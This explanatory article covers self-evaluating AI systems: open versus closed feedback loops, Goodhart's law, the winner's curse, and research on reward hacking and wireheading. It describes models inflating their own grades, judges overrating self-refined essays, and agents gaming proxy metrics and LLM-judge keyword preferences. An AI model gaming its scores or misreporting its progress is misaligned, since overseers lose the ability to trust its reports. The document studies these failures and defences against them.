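# Feedback loops in AI systems that evaluate themselves: why their own scores rise, and how to tell an open loop from a closed one

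## What is a self-evaluating AI system, and when is its feedback loop closed?

A self-evaluating AI system grades its own work and uses the grade to decide what to learn, keep or report. For example, a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, might write several answers to a question, grade each one out of five, and then train to produce more answers like those it graded highest. This training tends to raise the grades, but it may not improve the answers.

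Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built such a loop at Meta and New York University. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small specialized dataset, with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then generated its own training data. It wrote four answers to each new question and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average became the answer's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair, unless their scores were equal. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced a second model, which wrote and graded the answers in the 6,942 pairs used to train a third.

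Developers usually train a separate grader on human preferences and then freeze it, so the grader's quality limits what the model can learn. A model that grades itself could become a better grader as it learns. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. In their core sample, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. They found that the reliability of whatever does the grading is a bottleneck in every branch of the field.

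### The parts of the loop

The *system* is whatever changes from one round to the next. For Yuan and colleagues, that was the model's weights. For an agent, a model that works towards a goal in steps and with tools, it may be the prompts and code around the model. The *output* is what the system produces, which for Yuan and colleagues was an answer. The *target quality* is what people want to measure, such as how helpful the answers are or what share of them is correct, and the *score* is the number used to estimate it. An *internal score* comes from the system's own judgements, answers or tests. The *decision* is what the score settles, which for Yuan and colleagues was the choice of winner and loser. Scores can also settle decisions outside training. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of grading by language models, also covers systems that leave the weights unchanged and use a grade to pick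 the best of several candidate answers or to revise a draft.

A *reward* is a number that training is meant to increase. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers, each answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. *Preference training* uses data that record only which of two answers was preferred, and it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method of this type.

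A *model judge* is a language model or other learned scorer that grades outputs. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for a checker with a guarantee, such as a program that accepts only valid proofs. A model judge has no such guarantee. Some systems don't use written grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one such system, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it, so the answer the model was already most likely to write gets the highest score.

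Developers keep *held-out tasks* out of training so that a model cannot do well on them from memory. This guards against overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its practice questions and little else. It does not correct lenient grading, because a model that grades its own answers too generously will do the same on new questions.

Why scores rise depends more on how people use them than on where they come from. A *development signal* is any score, internal or external, that decides what the system learns, changes or keeps. An *audit* is a measurement used only to check the result. Yuan and colleagues used both. During training, they saved a copy of the model every 200 steps, and Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared each copy's answers to 253 questions with those of the previous copy. The researchers used these comparisons to decide when to stop training, so they were a development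 signal even though Claude 2 was an outside model. Separately, GPT-4 compared the finished models on 256 test questions, and the researchers made a similar comparison themselves. The published procedure does not feed those results back into training, so these comparisons count as audits.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the general reason a score drifts away from the quality it is meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

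*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between score and quality. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a tall team, but probably not the best one. Extremal Goodhart occurs when hard optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. Causal Goodhart occurs when score and quality are correlated without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a learned grader may come to reward length, and selecting answers by that grader then yields longer answers of the same quality. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the score. The 2022 paper does not study this case because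 its models were too weak for such strategies, but it says later systems might be capable of them.

How much damage the law does depends on the kind of error in the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the matter in one line:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G the goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. Suppose that the goal and the discrepancy are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, but a higher score still indicates a better answer. This is a weak, tolerable form of Goodhart's law. Suppose instead that very large discrepancies are more common than very large differences in real quality (the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's). The correlation between M and G then turns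 negative among the top values of M, so beyond some point a higher score indicates worse work.

A self-evaluating system may be able to produce the discrepancy that the equation treats as outside the system's control. The loop is closed if the system can do this and open if it can't.

### What "closed" means

The oldest definition of a closed loop comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook, defines a closed loop as a cycle of systems that influence one another, and an open loop as the same arrangement with the connection broken. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it burns for its set hours whatever the temperature of the house. A thermostat closes the loop by using that temperature to control the boiler. Feedback mostly helps engineers, since it corrects for cold weather and open windows, although it can also carry sensor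 noise into the system. By the textbook companion's definition, every AI system that learns from its own grades is closed-loop, so the definition cannot distinguish sound systems from unsound ones.

In the Google DeepMind position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) calls a *system* closed when nothing goes in or out. An observer outside the system assesses the agent inside it, but the agent can never receive that assessment and has to learn from stand-ins within the system, such as reward functions and critics. Schaul considers the most common pitfall to be a badly designed critic that becomes exploitable over time. He is still optimistic, and argues that a closed system could in principle master any desired capability if its feedback stayed aligned with the observer's aims and its experience and resources were broad enough.

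Rising scores call for another definition, and "closed" has this meaning from here on. A loop is *closed* when two links are both present:

1. The score steers the system, which is to say that it decides what the system learns, changes or keeps.
2. The system can move the score by some route that leaves the target quality where it was.

A loop is *open* when at least one of these links is missing. Yuan and colleagues' model has both. Its grades determine which pairs it trains on, and the grading prompt leaves ways to score higher without knowing more. An answer earns its fourth point partly for being well organised and clearly written "from an AI Assistant's perspective", a style that a model can presumably learn faster than it can gain knowledge.

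A closed loop in this sense can still take in information from outside. Yuan and colleagues gave theirs human-written examples and took the new questions from a separate, fixed model. A fully sealed system can also have a score that is hard to inflate. In an example of Schaul's, an agent writes mathematical proofs, a proof checker tests them, and the agent earns a point for each new valid proof of a statement from a given collection. No information comes in from outside, but fluent nonsense still earns nothing. The agent may also invent lemmas, but these go on a separate, unscored list, because otherwise it could add easy statements to the scored collection and earn points without making progress.

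Chen and colleagues use "closed" in a different sense, for a loop in which the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. In the sense used here, a human reviewer opens the loop only if the system cannot win the reviewer's approval except by doing good work.

### Two places for a thermometer

An engineer would call a thermostat a closed loop because the thermometer's reading switches the heater on and off. But if the thermometer is on an inside wall across the room from the heater, the loop is open in the sense used here for scores, because the heater's only practical way to change the reading is to warm the air in the room, which is what the occupants want.

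Suppose the thermometer is right beside the heater. The wiring and the engineer's diagram stay the same, but the heater can now bring the thermometer to the set temperature by warming a few centimetres of air, so the loop is closed in both senses. Penn State University's *Thermostatic Radiator Valve*, a 2013 maintenance bulletin, describes this problem in real buildings. A sensor mounted too close to the steam pipe picks up the pipe's heat, so the valve shuts early and the occupants complain of the cold. In the bulletin's photograph, somebody has turned the dial up to its maximum of 5 to compensate. The bulletin's remedy is a new sensor that reads the temperature away from the heat source.

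| Case | Feedback of any kind (engineers) | No outside information (Schaul) | Score steers, and has a side route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler on a timer | open | open | open |
| Thermostat, thermometer across the room | closed | open | open |
| Thermostat, thermometer beside the heater | closed | open | closed |
| Sealed agent with a proof checker | closed | closed | nearly open |
| Model that trains on its own grades | closed | open | closed |

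People who worry about self-grading AI often compare it to audio feedback. In *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Brodsky quotes the IBM researcher Kush Varshney on how errors and noise get amplified when a microphone comes too close to a speaker. Some loops do behave like that. The problem with the radiator is harder to notice because it makes no noise. The sensor settles at the right temperature, so anyone who looks only at the sensor will conclude that the heating works.

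A sensor can also be wrong without closing the loop. The US Department of Energy advises householders to keep thermostats away from sunlight, draughts and doorways, which cause "ghost readings". Sunlight on a thermostat makes its reading wrong, but the heater has no control over the sunlight. An inaccurate score is therefore not necessarily one that the system can influence.

### Openness belongs to a measurement, and comes in degrees

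A system is therefore closed or open only with respect to a particular score. If a second thermometer were placed on the far wall of the badly heated room and connected to nothing, the loop through the first thermometer would stay closed, while the second would only show that the room is cold. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' model is closed with respect to its own grades but open with respect to the GPT-4 comparison, because the result of that comparison is not fed back into the system.

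An audit stays open only as long as people don't use it to make decisions. If a team reads the audit after every round and keeps the version that scored best, the audit has become a development signal. An open measurement can still be a poor one, because GPT-4 may well favour the same confident, tidy answers as the model's own grading, in which case the audit repeats the mistake. Independence requires more than the absence of a feedback link. Roughly, once we know an answer's real quality, the error in one score should not help us predict the error in the other (conditional independence).

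Openness is also a matter of degree, even in the engineers' sense. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay that proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, acknowledges that no system is truly open-loop, because inputs and outputs are never completely separate in the physical world. The discussion below the essay describes some systems as "more closed than others".

When the feedback is a score, how closed the loop is depends first on how much the score influences the model's development. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2's verdicts to decide when to stop training, and the model's own grades to pick the winner and loser in 10,906 pairs of responses over two rounds. Both are development signals, but the grades, and any mistakes in them, had far more opportunity to shape the model.

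The degree also depends on how easy the side route is compared with honest improvement. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run the code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They report that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger with more reliable signals, though they call this a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law. Even with a proof checker, Schaul's proof-writing agent might still collect points for many trivially different proofs of one easy theorem.

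A system in a closed loop can still improve, even in the same round in which it inflates its score, and under some conditions most of the gain is real. But the score alone can't show whether the system's work has improved.

A system's own scores can rise in several ways without the system getting better. Selecting the highest of many noisy grades can make luck look like progress. Self-reward trains a model towards whatever its own judge overrates. If two graders share the same errors, the second can confirm the first's mistakes. An agent that writes or edits its own tests can make them easier to pass. A system whose outputs reach its users or its training data can change the data later used to grade it.

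## Why does the best score rise when nothing has improved?

Every test score contains some luck. A model that can solve half of all problems of a certain kind may solve 46 of one set of 100 and 55 of the next. If a loop scores many versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score, it tends to keep a lucky one, and its log then shows progress that would disappear on new problems. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. It can happen even when the judge is unbiased and nothing games the test. The loop is still closed, because the system uses the score to choose what to keep, and luck can raise the score without raising quality.

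### A loop in which no change can help

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated how far luck alone can carry a score. They considered a *null loop*, an improvement loop in which no proposed change can help. The loop scores a starting system and then N proposals on a fixed set of tasks, and it accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. The calculation makes these assumptions:

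- Every proposal has exactly the same true quality as the starting system.
- The errors in the scores are independent of one another and follow the same continuous distribution, so ties never occur.
- The audit's errors average zero for whatever system the loop ends up with.

Since true quality never varies, the current version is always the one with the luckiest error so far. The loop accepts the first proposal if its error is the larger of two, which has a chance of 1/2. It accepts the second if its error is the largest of three, a chance of 1/3, and so on up to the last proposal, with a chance of 1/(N+1). The expected number of accepted changes is the sum of these chances:

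1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1)

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000.

The reported gain is the final score minus the starting score. The final score contains the largest of N+1 errors, while the starting score contains an ordinary error that is zero on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

expected reported gain = σ × m

where σ is the noise (the standard deviation of the errors) and m is the expected maximum of N+1 draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 draws, m is 2.51. The expected audited gain is zero, because true quality has not changed and the audit's errors average out.

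For example, suppose a model answers 100 true-or-false questions on a subject it knows nothing about, and each rewording of its instructions only reshuffles its guesses. Its true success rate is 50%, so the noise is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. After 99 rewordings, the expected reported gain is 5 × 2.51, or about 12.5 points. The log would typically show about four accepted improvements and a rise from 50% to 62.5%, but the model would still get only half of any new questions right.

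The same formula gives the other figures in this table, for a true success rate of 50%.

| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Reported gain with 100 tasks | Reported gain with 400 tasks | Expected audited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points | 0 |

Most of the false gain comes from the early proposals. With 100 tasks, scoring forty times as many proposals adds only about 6 points to the gain, whereas using four times as many tasks halves it for any number of proposals. The gain grows with the total number of candidates scored across all rounds, so 25 rounds of four proposals inflate the score as much as one round of 100.

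### Shared luck and real differences

Real loops usually test every version on the same tasks, so the versions' scores share some of their error. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the scores are high, and this shared error cancels when the loop compares two versions. If the errors were perfectly correlated, no proposal would ever beat the current version and the loop would accept nothing. If all versions share half of their error variance and the other half is independent, the reported gain in the example is multiplied by √0.5, falling from 12.5 points to 8.9. The expected number of accepted changes stays at 4.2, because the order of the independent errors is still random. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore offer the null loop as a reference point, not as a bound on what real loops do.

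Real proposals also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, modelled a loop that writes several proposals per round and picks the one with the best score. Let s be the spread of the proposals' true effects and e the spread of the errors that they do not share. If both follow bell curves, the real part of the winner's lead over the average proposal is, on average, this fraction of the measured lead:

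s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 2 points and e is 4, only a fifth of the lead is real. In the null loop, s is zero, so none of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang then ran such loops with Alibaba's Qwen models. The models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems (the TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K datasets, respectively). In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a small, reused set of tasks. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 tasks that the loop never used.

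The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the setting. In a study whose design the researchers fixed in advance, the loop's final score exceeded its accuracy on the unused tasks by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 tasks to select rewrites, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The Banking77 loops with 16 tasks came close to a null loop. Their own scores rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused tasks ended 0.6 points lower, a difference within the noise. On TREC, however, loops with 16 tasks really gained about 14 points, so an inflated score can accompany a large improvement.

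The score is most misleading when there is little left to improve. When Hu and Tang started a newer Qwen model from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 tasks showed gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 by their own scores, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. They found the same pattern in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts. With 16 validation tasks, its own scores showed a gain of 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this finding casts doubt on the tool's internal scores but not on its published gains.

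### Using the same test again and again

The null loop's proposals are independent of the test. A system that sees its scores can do better than chance, because each score carries a little information about the answers. Suppose a program submits 100 random answer sheets for the same 100 true-or-false questions and learns each sheet's score. It keeps the sheets that scored above 50, which average about 54 correct answers, and answers each question as most of those sheets did. Pooling the sheets adds up their small advantages, so the combined sheet gets about 72 answers right, compared with 62.5 for the best single sheet. With 1,000 random sheets, the combined score is about 97, though the program still has no knowledge of the subject.

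In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this problem *adaptive dependence* because later proposals depend on earlier results from the same test. They distinguish it from the luck of picking the best candidate in a round and from the growing chance of at least one mistake over many rounds. Standard statistical corrections for multiple tests handle both of those, but they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

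Statisticians worked on adaptive dependence long before language models began improving themselves. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which lets analysts query one test set many times in succession. It uses techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals little about any single item. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, protects competition leaderboards by releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Under that rule, the program would get no useful information from most of the random answer sheets.

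Reusing the same tasks can also restrain a loop. A version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those tasks, so a challenger has to beat a higher score than the version would usually get. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. In their loops with 16 tasks, the measured gains from changes accepted against an earlier winner were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicted for a fresh set of tasks. The pattern fits lock-in, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

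Fresh tasks in every round would remove the lock-in, but they would give the loop a new chance to be wrong each time. Even if every proposal were slightly harmful, the loop would accept one whenever luck raised its score by more than the harm lowered it. Each accepted change would reduce the system's true quality but be logged as a gain.

Reusing a test set has often caused less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Sun and colleagues and Chen, Zhu and Zheng both cite studies that found this for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, even though thousands of researchers had reused the test sets. The worst case assumes someone who exploits every score as efficiently as the answer-sheet program does, and people trying to build better image classifiers don't usually work that way.

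The size of the test set probably matters too. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the noise in the score is about 0.2 points for a classifier that is right 75% of the time. By the null-loop formula, even 1,000 useless proposals would raise the best score by only about 0.6 points. Self-improvement loops often select on a few hundred tasks or fewer, so ImageNet's reassuring record may not apply to them.

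### Two searches by AI agents

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 104 hours to train a raw language model with 4 billion weights into a useful assistant. The agents could request a score on six development tasks at any time, and they requested 255 full evaluations. The best single score rose from 16.1 to 66.9.

The agents noticed in their records that their best scores tended to run high, so they re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If first scores had been equally likely to fall above or below that average, a split at least this lopsided would have had a probability of 0.003. The winner's curse was therefore present but tiny. First scores were too high by 0.4 points on average and 1.1 at most, in a search that gained about 50 points.

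Repeat evaluations on the same tasks can't detect luck in the choice of tasks. To check for that, Zhou and colleagues used a second suite of six tasks that they didn't tell the agents about. The model's score on this suite rose from 8.7 to 46.7 after training, close to the 48.0 scored by the official assistant version of the same model. Selection on noise explains very little of this improvement.

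*RSIBench-Data*, by Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark in which agents write training data for a fixed model, see the trained model's score and try again. Four agents each worked on six tests, for a total of 24 searches. In 23 of them, the agent continued after reaching its best score. Of those 23, 18 (78%) ended with an attempt that scored below the best, and the other five tied it. The agents could still submit an earlier version, so the 78% describes their last attempts rather than what they submitted.

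The 78% is weak evidence either way about whether the agents got worse. By definition, no later attempt can beat a search's best score, so every search that continued past its best score had to end in a tie or a decline, and a null loop would produce the same pattern.

Meng and colleagues also report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches, which they take as a sign that agents learn from feedback. In a null loop, where all k attempts are of equal quality, the first has a 1/k chance of being the best, so the chance that a later one beats it is 1 − 1/k. The median search had four or five usable attempts, so this would happen 75% to 80% of the time by luck alone. Ties would lower that number, and they must have been common on the tests where models solved only a few of 100 tasks. Even so, 14 out of 24 (58%) is no evidence of learning by itself. The size of some jumps is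 better evidence. On a set of competition maths problems, one agent stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then reached 55%, a jump far too large to be luck.

When Meng and colleagues re-evaluated the chosen versions on the same tasks, the new scores differed from the old ones by an average of 3.89 points across 12 searches. One fell from 64% to 52%, and another rose from 48% to 53%. Under the winner's curse, such scores should fall on average, though individual scores can still rise.

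### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Requiring more than a higher score to accept a change could protect a loop from false gains. Sun and colleagues designed such a rule, called REUSE, which lets a loop use one test set throughout a search while limiting the chance of accepting even one change that doesn't help.

REUSE compares each candidate with the current version on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most about half of these. REUSE accepts the candidate only if a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce at least as many wins. The system that proposes candidates receives no test scores. It receives only the name of the accepted candidate, if there is one, and feedback from separate development data.

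This secrecy makes adaptive dependence countable. The proposals can depend on the test set only through the history of past decisions, and there is a limited number of possible histories. Sun and colleagues divide a total error budget α, for example 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise in any of them. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

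δ = α × w × v / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1))

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place the p accepted changes among the earlier rounds, and the power of K is the number of possible combinations of the candidates that won each time and the one now being tested. The weights w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) keep the total within α.

The budget for each comparison shrinks quickly. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, it is 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the two versions differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, a candidate at that stage would have to be about 6 percentage points better for the rule to accept it reliably.

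Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the search 30 times. They called an accepted change false if it brought no gain on 50,000 examples that no method had used. These are some of their results with a test set of 2,000 examples:

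| Rule for accepting a change | Real gain (points) | Accepted changes per run | False changes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round, if it beats the current version | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Search over a population of high scorers | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 |
| Separate test of each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
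| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The population search had the highest share of false changes, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none. Dividing the 5% equally also let through no false changes, but at this test size it rejected most of the real improvements too. With 10,000 examples, this simpler rule gained 6.90 points, close to the 7.19 gained by REUSE.

The least demanding rule in the table made 75 false changes and still gained as much as REUSE, so most of those mistakes must have been nearly harmless. Its own test set overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points. The exact count of false changes should be treated with some caution, because even a test on 50,000 examples can misclassify a change whose effect is close to zero. In this experiment, REUSE mainly improved the record, since someone reading its log could believe every entry.

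Hu and Tang reached a compatible result with much smaller test sets. They tried several stricter rules, including a standard significance test and a rule that selects a candidate on half the tasks and confirms it on the other half. None beat simple acceptance over whole runs. The significance test lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC because, with so few tasks, it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

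If the aim is only to measure how much a system has improved, a small audit takes fewer resources. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth of the resources the search did. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred unused tasks.

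## What happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward?

In the null loop, luck alone raised the score. A model that grades its own work can raise its score more directly, by giving itself full marks. If the grade is also the reward in training, doing this earns more reward than honest work, unless the honest work would also get full marks.

Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats it as a special case of *reward hacking* (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend) in which the system interferes with the measurement itself. In most other reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. For example, a robot hand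 learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

### Why full marks beat honest work

The idea goes back to a 2011 thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They gave an idealised agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets it rewrite its own inputs. The agent's reward, a number from 0 to 1, is one of those inputs, so the agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step.

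The agent doesn't even have to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and r the average reward for honest work in a world that contains one. Using the box earns at least P on average. Ignoring it earns at most P × r + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box is there. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a fixed goal or to predict their inputs would also use it. Of the four types they considered, only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because inputs it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world.

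Africa and Ting proved a simpler version for an agent that already has the means to manipulate its reward. Rewards again run from 0 to 1, and the lemma has three assumptions:

- Manipulation always earns the full reward of 1.
- No honest action earns more than r on average, and r is less than 1.
- The agent can manipulate its reward in every situation.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much as a reward now. An agent that always manipulates earns

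1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No agent can earn more, since 1 is the highest reward at any step. An agent that acts honestly once and then does whatever pays best earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first total exceeds the second by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns 0.8, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward with each honest step, however much it values the future.

The proof is short because its assumptions nearly imply the conclusion. It identifies the behaviour with the highest reward but doesn't show that training will find it. When a model grades itself, each action consists of an answer and a grade, and the reward depends only on the grade. A good answer with full marks gets the same reward as nonsense with full marks, so the lemma predicts inflated grades but not whether the answers get better or worse.

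### What two small models did

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small language models from Meta and Mistral AI. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning for 500 rounds on 100 examples of a task, under three conditions:

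- **Outside reward:** the model answered, and the reward was the answer's true score.
- **Ignored self-grade:** the model answered and then graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- **Self-grade as reward:** the model answered and graded its answer with the same prompts, and the grade was the reward.

The last two conditions differ only in whether the grade controls the reward, so comparing them separates the effect of the incentive from ordinary overconfidence.

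On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it came from the model's own grades, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward. The models' grades were therefore far too high even without the incentive, which added about 0.37. On the film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade didn't affect the reward, inflation was near zero or negative on both the reviews and the arithmetic, which have clear right and wrong answers.

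Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up. Another possible explanation is that training adjusted the answers as well as the grades, so as long as the grades varied, answers that tended to get higher grades became more likely. This could improve a model's arithmetic if its grades tended to be higher for correct answers. Once the model gave every answer full marks, all answers would get the same reward and the improvement would stop. Another possibility is that Mistral could already add single digits before training.

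The summarisation figures depend on ROUGE, a measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. An accuracy of 0.05 doesn't mean 5% of the summaries were good. A summary that most readers would give seven out of ten might score 0.2 because it uses different words, and an accurate grade of 0.7 would then count as inflation of 0.5. Some of the 0.55 inflation may come from this mismatch of scales. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, since both were scored with ROUGE.

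The experiment is also small, and larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it less obviously. A commenter on *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, an online post about the work, noticed that Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve at the very end of training. The reply was that the rise was within wide error bands and that longer runs might be worth trying. According to the post, wireheading is not a large concern now because developers usually curate self-graded data before training on it, but it could become one if models learned continuously from their own grades without supervision.

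### Scores can inflate without any training

In *self-refinement*, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it, often several times in one conversation. Its weights don't change, but it still revises each draft to get a better score.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, gave advice and a score out of ten, and another, the author, rewrote the essay. After five rounds, 23 paid annotators with humanities backgrounds scored the essays using the same criteria. Three annotators read each version, and none saw two versions from the same sequence of rewrites.

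The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the rewriting went on, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but the annotators' scores improved in the later rounds, so GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed less.

When GPT-3.5 judged each essay on its own, without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the annotators', so poor judgment alone doesn't explain the gap seen with the conversation included. Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the history the author and the judge could see. The gap was clear when both saw the same one or three earlier rounds, and larger with three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads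 both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

A later study, *RefineBench* (2025), supports the finding that the work stalls, though not that the judge's score rises anyway. It scored answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields against checklists, and most models gained little from five turns of self-refinement. Even models trained to reason at length kept correcting the aspects they had addressed at the start and missed the others.

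*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote another model's instructions and learned the LLM judge's preference for certain keywords. The program made the model open every explanation with a fixed paragraph full of those words, which raised the score but added no meaning.

The problem also appears when the score comes from running code. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised programs to improve an easily computed measure of performance. The measure improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, which tests algorithm design. Some of these false gains may come from luck, as in a null loop, rather than from exploitation. None of these three studies repeats the essay experiment, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect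 holds for current models.

### Why quality often rises before it falls

The annotators did see improvement, but on most criteria it stopped after one round of rewriting. In longer loops the early improvement can be very large, which makes the later decline easy to miss.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems. After each answer, they asked the model itself "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Unlike Africa and Ting, they trained the model only on its answers, so it could learn to write answers that it would accept but not to write down a high grade.

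Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a model trained with the correct answers. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The explanations had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for such a curve. Its experiments used a "gold" grader with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement. The researchers had the gold grader compare pairs of answers and trained smaller graders on the results. They then optimised a model's answers against a smaller grader and used the gold grader to track the answers' quality.

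They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the *KL divergence* between the original and optimised models, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have shifted. When a system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in true quality follows

gain = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, it follows

gain = d × (α − β × log d)

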